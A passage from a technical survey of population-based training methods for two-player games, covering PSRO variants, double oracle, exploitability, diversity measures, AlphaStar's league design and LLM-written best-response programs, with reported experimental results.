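The limit of n − 1 steps helps little when n is astronomically large. Zhang and Sandholm show how slow the method can be with a game in which two players each name a number and the larger one wins. The winner scores 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one. If the largest number in the population is M, the best response is never above M + 1, so each step raises the largest number by at most one. This is the slow climb up the ladder again, in a game without cycles.

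The players can enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, so a game with very few states can allow a huge range of numbers. With 30 digits there are more than a billion possible numbers, and double oracle from a random start would need hundreds of millions of steps on average, even though the game has a Nash equilibrium with only one strategy, the largest number.

An approximate solution can take much less computation than an exact one. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player chooses a string of k digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium needs all 2^k strings, but after 2t steps the method is within 1/t of equilibrium. They also point out that tens or hundreds of steps often produce strong play in games too large to enumerate.

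Some variants reduce the number of steps by changing what the players can mix. In ordinary PSRO, a player picks one agent before the match and follows it throughout. In *extensive-form double oracle*, a player can instead mix agents at each decision, so a few agents yield many combinations. In games with a tree structure, such as poker, the number of steps is then at most polynomial in the size of the game. *Self-play PSRO* also adds agents that randomize their actions, in the hope that one of them can replace many predictable agents.

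### Exploitability that rises before it falls

Developers rarely run PSRO until it stops, so they need the mixture to be good at every step, which PSRO does not guarantee. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, X, Y and Z, in which Y beats X by 1, Z beats Y by 2, and X and Z tie.

| Population | PSRO's mixture | A best response wins | Least exploitable mixture | A best response wins |
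|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| X, Y | Y | 2 | 2/3 X, 1/3 Y | 2/3 |
| X, Y, Z | Z | 0 | Z | 0 |

A developer who stopped PSRO after one step would have a worse player than at the start. Y is the right choice if Z doesn't exist, and PSRO doesn't take Z into account until it has trained an agent to play it. McAleer and colleagues built a larger game of this type, with nine actions, in which exploitability rises at every step except the last.

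Their remedy, *anytime double oracle*, restricts one player to the population and lets the opponent use every strategy in the game. Its solution is the least exploitable mixture in the table above. Exploitability never rises, because adding an agent leaves all the old mixtures available. But the method must add a new agent each time. Against 2/3 X and 1/3 Y, both Y and Z win 2/3, and training would stall if the best-response procedure kept returning Y, which is already in the population.

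In a large game, nobody can list all of the opponent's strategies. *Anytime PSRO* therefore trains one opponent continuously, while a no-regret rule such as exponential weights shifts the mixture away from agents that lose to that opponent. The opponent is only approximately a best response, so the guarantee no longer holds. In Leduc poker with neural networks, exploitability fell about as far as with PSRO but much more smoothly. In Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes, it fell further than with PSRO. In a third game, PSRO took about 5 million matches to get back down to the exploitability of a random starting agent, while *Anytime PSRO* stayed less exploitable than PSRO throughout.

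### Approximate best responses and the cost of the table

With neural networks, step 3 of PSRO finds a good response but rarely the best one. If training doesn't produce an agent that beats the mixture, the mixture may be unbeatable or the training may have been too short, and the stopping rule doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO in Leduc poker with neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play for neural networks. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first and then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that fictitious play learned a more accurate mixture at decisions deep in the game, while PSRO mixes only between complete agents. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker programs because it had trained its agents to beat flawed opponents.

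Filling in the payoff table also takes a lot of computation. A population of 20 agents has 190 pairs, so at the 3,000 matches per pair that McAleer and colleagues played in Leduc poker, it would need 570,000 matches. In *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) avoid the table by training the new agent and the opposing mixture against each other, as in Anytime PSRO, and they train several new agents in parallel. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, they report similar exploitability to earlier versions of PSRO with a tenth of the data and a fiftieth of the running time. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) also aims to remove the matches needed for the table.

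### Choosing the agent that improves the population most

Each new agent in PSRO is a best response to one mixture, but adding it may do little to strengthen the population as a whole. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that this problem affects every rule that computes the mixture from the payoff table alone. For any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which the rule either never reaches a Nash equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, the equilibrium is a single strategy that a rule with more information would find in three steps.

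Their method, Global PSRO, evaluates a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its agents can achieve. Each round has two phases.

1. **Explore.** The method takes one mixture from the payoff table and draws several others at random. It then trains a response to each. A single network learns all of these responses, with the mixture as part of its input, which keeps the cost down.
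2. **Select.** For each response, the method estimates what the population exploitability would be if that response joined. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent that it trained to make the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and two sizes of Goofspiel. Every method trained on the same total amount of play, and the results are averages over four runs. The table shows the estimated population exploitability in the largest game, Goofspiel with 13 cards. It includes the best variant of NeuPL, a version of PSRO that stores the whole population in one network.

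| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with a Nash mixture | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.369 | 0.230 |

The final gap between Global PSRO and the next best method is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, but the estimates are still noisy. Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, which must be estimation error because adding agents can't raise the true value. Population exploitability also makes ordinary PSRO look better than it is, since it is computed for the best mixture each population contains, not the one PSRO would play.

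Most of the gain came from the selection step. Results got much worse when the researchers picked one of the responses at random, or trained only the response to the usual mixture. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only a little. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with a Nash mixture did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, probably because the game is so small that the population soon covers most of it.

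### Best responses written by language models

A best response can be a program instead of a neural network. In *LLM-PSRO* (2025), a language model reads the opponents' source code and writes a program to beat them. The method keeps the best of several attempts, and its developers tested the programs only against one another.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) added feedback and outside opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of it, then wrote a program to play against them. The researchers compared three procedures: a single attempt, up to ten revisions based on the score, and AlphaEvolve, a system that makes many variants of a program and develops the ones that score well. Each run added 20 programs.

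One test was a match of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. The even mixture would average zero net wins, so the test rewards programs that detect patterns without becoming predictable themselves. The table shows net wins per match.

| Method | Average result | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
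| Language model, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 predicting each move directly | 193.2 | 67.2 |

The language model's programs did far better than the neural networks that PSRO trained in the usual way. Gemma 3, a smaller language model, won more on average than the programs but lost more to its worst opponent. It also has to run in every round, whereas a finished program needs no language model. The language model needed information about the opponents to write good programs, and without it, single attempts lost by 614 to their worst opponent.

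Programs are also easier to inspect than networks. The best one combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and gave much more weight to those that had worked recently. It averaged 238 net wins, which would have put it between second and third place in the original competition. Gemini was probably trained on text about such strategies, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge, but it still had to adapt them to this mixture of opponents.

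In Leduc poker over 100 hands, the AlphaEvolve version lost 4.4 to the opponent it did worst against, while PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4. The low figure is only limited evidence that the AlphaEvolve version is hard to exploit, because the test used just three opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and one that plays a fixed strategy close to a Nash equilibrium. The last is hard to beat, but it doesn't adapt to exploit mistakes. A program trained against the AlphaEvolve version might win much more, as the adversary did against KataGo.

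## Keeping a varied population

PSRO keeps every agent it trains, so its payoff table grows at each step. A developer who can keep only a fixed number of agents has to drop some, and dropping those with the lowest scores may remove an agent that the population needs later. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors population, that rule removed scissors, the only strategy that could have stopped paper from taking over.

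### How many agents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues worked out how large a fixed-size population must be to avoid cycling. They assume that a game's strategies fall into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. As in the spinning top, the layers widen from the top down to a widest layer and then narrow again. Training repeatedly produces an agent that beats every current member of the population and replaces an old one.

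Under these assumptions, the population keeps improving if it can hold at least as many strategies as there are in the highest layer it has reached. A population that is still below the widest layer needs room for as many strategies as that layer contains.

1. The newcomer beats the strongest members, so it can't come from a lower layer than theirs.
2. If it comes from the same layer, it must differ from every member already there, because no strategy beats itself.
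3. As long as newcomers come from that layer, the population fills up with different strategies from it. Once it holds the whole layer, nothing in the layer beats every member, so the next newcomer comes from a higher one.
4. Above the widest layer, higher layers are never larger, so the population is still big enough.

Step 3 depends on which member leaves. Czarnecki and his co-authors let the newcomer replace any member, but this can let the population cycle forever. Suppose a population of three consists of rock and two very weak agents. If paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and so on, the weak agents stay and the strongest member keeps cycling. Replacing the oldest member prevents this.

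The earlier game in which B beats rock, paper and scissors has two layers, B alone and the other three below it, so the theorem requires three places. With one place, the method is plain self-play, which may never try B. Two places are enough to escape the cycle in this game, because once the population holds rock and paper, scissors beats paper but loses to rock, and only B beats both.

Real training rarely finds an agent that beats every member of the population, and often accepts one that wins on average. Czarnecki and colleagues used this weaker rule in their experiments. They started with the weakest agents from their sample of a game, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Choosing the weakest such agent imitates learning in small steps. In the game with B, if every win is worth 1, the procedure gives these results.

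| Places | Starting population | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper, scissors, rock and so on, forever |
| 2 | rock, paper | goes round the same cycle |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | adds B, which then fills all three places |

In a population with two places, held by rock and paper, paper has a positive average score because it beats rock and ties with itself. Paper then replaces rock, which had kept scissors out. With three places, rock, paper and scissors each average zero against the population, so only B qualifies.

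The samples from real games behaved similarly. Small populations cycled in every game. Larger ones became stronger before they got stuck in a cycle, and above some critical size, almost all populations reached the best strategies. No population was large enough to do this in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in a game that follows the Elo formula. The critical sizes for the real games are based on samples of about 1,000 agents per game, and the full games may need far larger populations.

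Nobody can work out the required population size from the rules of a large game. Czarnecki and colleagues note that finding the widest layer means searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. They conclude that agents that start strong, because they search ahead or have learned from human games, should need a smaller population.

### Training on strengths

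A large population can also contain little variety. *Rectified Nash response*, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the PSRO loop to produce different kinds of agent. It computes a Nash mixture of the population as usual. Each agent in the mixture then trains separately against only the members it already beats or ties, weighted as in the mixture, and the resulting agents all join the population.

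Balduzzi and his co-authors proved that this training maximizes a quantity they call effective diversity. If p_i is the weight of agent i in the Nash mixture, it is

d = sum over all pairs i, j of p_i × p_j × max(Δ(i, j), 0)

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy has weight 1/3 and three of the nine ordered pairs are wins worth 1, so d = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, it has all the weight and d is zero.

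Training agents on opponents they already beat can keep their styles distinct, as the disc game shows. When rock, paper and scissors are each 0.5 from the centre, each beats one of the others by about 0.22. If each agent takes a training step of length 0.1 against the opponent it beats, all three move outwards to a distance of 0.59, and the winning margin grows to 0.30. If each takes the same step against the opponent it loses to, all three move inwards to 0.42, and the margin shrinks to 0.15. The three styles converge in this second case because, for example, rock becomes more like scissors when it trains against paper.

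Ordinary PSRO stops in this game as soon as it has three such agents, because an equal mixture of them ties with every opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues want the population to keep expanding toward the edge, because agents there win by more against a weak opponent, such as one that always plays rock.

Rectified Nash response was tested on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player divided 10 coins among three areas, and the player who won more areas won the game. In differentiable Lotto, each player spread a fixed amount of resources over points on a map to attract nine customers. Each comparison let both populations mix their agents as well as possible. At the same number of training runs, rectified Nash response beat plain self-play, PSRO with a Nash mixture and PSRO with equal weights in both games. Self-play did worse partly because it entered only its last agent. With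 all its agents included, it did slightly better than the two ordinary PSRO variants in Blotto but still came last in Lotto.

### Stopping at the wrong place

These were comparisons between populations, and one population can beat another without being close to a Nash equilibrium. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pipeline PSRO* that rectified Nash response can stop too early. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with B added, where a win with B is worth 0.4 and any other win is worth 1.

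Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors, and the Nash mixture becomes a third of each. Rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors, the two strategies it beats or ties. Against that mixture, rock earns 0.5 on average and B earns 0.4, so the best response is rock, which is already in the population. Training paper and scissors also adds nothing new, so training ends without B. An opponent who plays B then wins 0.4 every round. Ordinary PSRO would find B at this point, as in the earlier example.

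Rectified Nash response also fails in other games. In random games with 60 strategies, it rarely got close to a Nash equilibrium, and in Leduc poker it never reached low exploitability. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) also reports poor results in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where the method did not even make the population more diverse overall. The paper notes that the method is meant for symmetric games, and in poker the two seats differ. But McAleer and colleagues made Leduc poker symmetric by training one agent to play both seats, and the method still failed.

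### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, kept its population varied in a different way. In the game, two players build armies in real time, see only part of the map, and each command one of three races. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a "league" of 12 agents at the same time. The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves, which stayed in the league as opponents. By the end, the league had almost 900 frozen copies.

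| Type | Number | Opponents | Returns to its starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | current main agents, frozen copies | never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | main agents | after every copy it adds |
| League exploiter | 6 | all frozen copies | after a quarter of its copies |

Only the main agents were meant for use after training. Exploiters need to find opponents' weaknesses but don't have to play well in general. A main exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games. A league exploiter does so when it beats every player in the league at that rate. Both also add a copy after a time limit. If a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games, it spends part of its time playing earlier versions of the main agents, which are easier to beat.

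A main agent plays 35% of its games against the current main agents. Another 50% are against frozen copies of every kind, and the remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat. It chooses among the frozen copies by *prioritized fictitious self-play*, which gives an opponent a weight of

(1 − w)^k

where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and k is a positive setting. Suppose k = 2 and the league holds 100 frozen players. The agent beats 99 of them in 90% of games and always loses to the last one. The 99 have a weight of 0.01 each and the last has a weight of 1, so about half of the games are against it. With equal weights it would get 1% of the games, and an agent that trained for a good average could ignore it.

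Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed in a smaller setup with one map and one race. The next table adds one type of agent at a time. The last column shows how the whole league did against other leagues when both sides used their best mix of agents.

| League | Rating of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
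| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

They also compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column shows the agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Worst result against its own past |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
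| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained by plain self-play had nearly the highest rating, but it lost more than half of its games against some earlier version of itself. A developer who looked only at ratings would have missed this. Training only against past versions mostly prevented agents from forgetting how to beat them, but made learning much slower.

The final payoff table contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. One agent counted as beating another only if it won at least 70% of their games. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the league's variety came from the exploiters, which nobody intended to deploy.

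AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that the rating doesn't measure how well it would perform against someone who could play it repeatedly and study it. The main exploiters did become less successful over time, which is evidence of robustness against opponents trained in the same way.

### Where copying remains

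Leagues still copy networks often. Every AlphaStar agent began with the weights of a network trained to imitate human players on 971,000 recorded games, and exploiters returned to those weights when they were reset. In the smaller setup, agents trained without human data had a rating of only 149. Copying human play at the start raised the rating to 1,020, and further use of human data during training raised it to 1,540.

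Unlike in PBT, a copy never overwrites another agent. If an exploiter restarts from the human-trained network, its old strategy is kept as a frozen player. In rectified Nash response, each new agent starts with the weights of an existing agent, which stays in the population.

Some newer systems do remove agents by rating. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent, trains against a league of fixed size. A copy of the current agent replaces the league's lowest-rated member if the copy has a higher Elo rating. This could remove the only good counter to some style of play, as PBT did with scissors. But the agent also trains against its own past versions and a fixed set of deliberately flawed players, which stay regardless of their rating.

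### The price of a league

Nine of AlphaStar's 12 learning agents were exploiters, so about three quarters of the computing power went to agents whose only purpose was to improve the others. Training took 44 days on 384 of Google's TPU chips, 32 per agent, with about 192,000 matches running at once. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow the same design while consuming training data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed and generating it at 1/73. Its league had one main agent and four exploiters.

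Several methods try to get more from each agent. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives exploiters specific goals and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's exploiters did. *Pipeline PSRO* trains several agents at once, each against a mixture of those below it in a queue. It freezes only the lowest agent, once that agent stops improving, so it keeps PSRO's guarantee. In Leduc poker, it reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler way of running PSRO in parallel.

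A developer can also use a fixed league. The racing agent in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains against its own past versions and 20 fixed opponents. Four of these learned only to drive fast laps alone, and 16 are snapshots of agents that trained together. A fixed league needs no exploiters, but its opponents can't adapt to exploit new weaknesses in the learner.

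### Too many ways to lose

The stronger objection is that most variety is useless for training. The coding argument showed that tic-tac-toe policies can produce any pattern of wins and losses if they lose on purpose. Agents rewarded for getting different results from one another can therefore earn the reward by deliberately losing to different opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that asking agents to form cycles is likely to fail, because there are too many ways to lose that don't help the agents training against the loser.

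Effective diversity partly answers this objection. Adding a second copy of scissors or an agent that loses to everyone leaves it unchanged, since the Nash mixture gives the losing agent no weight. Balduzzi and colleagues admit another weakness. If every agent has a specific flaw that only one opponent can exploit, their method can fill the population with narrow specialists.

Other measures compare how agents behave instead of whom they beat. PSD-PSRO rewards new agents for choosing moves with different probabilities from the existing agents. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 13-card Goofspiel, again measuring population exploitability. When new agents trained against an equally weighted mix of existing agents, the reward lowered the final figure from 0.230 to 0.149. When they trained against a Nash mixture, the figure was 0.211 with the reward and 0.193 without it, a difference well within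 the uncertainty. Global PSRO still did much better, at 0.046. Adding a diversity reward to Global PSRO's search for candidates helped clearly in Leduc poker and inconsistently elsewhere. So variety is more useful for generating candidates than for deciding which ones to keep.

Another approach is to make agents compete only with similar ones. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write programs for a game in which a car chases an evader. A program with a novel strategy joined an archive. Any other program had to beat the most similar one in the archive to replace it. A weak program could therefore survive if its strategy was unusual. The best programs beat strong strategies designed by people, but the archive wasn't necessary for that result, because a simpler version that kept just one program per side achieved it too.

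### Recent leagues

*Learning to Contest* (2026) compares two ways of training six agents that share a resource to resist a selfish agent. A group with no protection has an exploitability score of 6. Training against one fixed adversary that always claims the resource gave scores from 1.90 to 2.24, compared with 1.20 to 1.51 for training against a growing pool of learned exploiters.

Training against outside opponents can also make an agent worse against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens with several methods. The method that included fixed outside opponents in training did best against all four outside opponents in the tests (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models). But its agents finished 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents.

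The same study tested the effect of copying varied teachers. Before self-play, each network learned to imitate six teachers. In one recipe, these came from five different learning algorithms and a rule-based program, and in another, they were six saved versions from a single algorithm. After self-play, the agents with the single-algorithm teachers beat those with the varied ones. One of the varied teachers was poor, winning only 63% of games against random play, so the result may reflect the teachers' quality more than their variety.

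Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses had decided every pairing. Narrow margins between similar agents may explain some of these cycles. The ranking also depended on the measure, and the agent that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten.

Agents trained against a varied population can still beat one another in a cycle. *VGC-Bench* (2025) compared three agents for competitive Pokémon that had trained with a single team. An agent trained only by fictitious play beat one that had learned to copy recorded games before using fictitious play, by 83 games to 17. The agent that had started by copying beat one trained by double oracle, also by 83 to 17, and the double-oracle agent beat the one trained only by fictitious play by 62 to 38. The results became more transitive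 when the agents trained with more teams.

League training also doesn't guarantee that agents will withstand a new exploiter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing agents and training a fresh opponent against each. League training and PSRO made agents harder to beat than the other methods did, but the opponent trained against the league agent still learned to win about 94% of its games.
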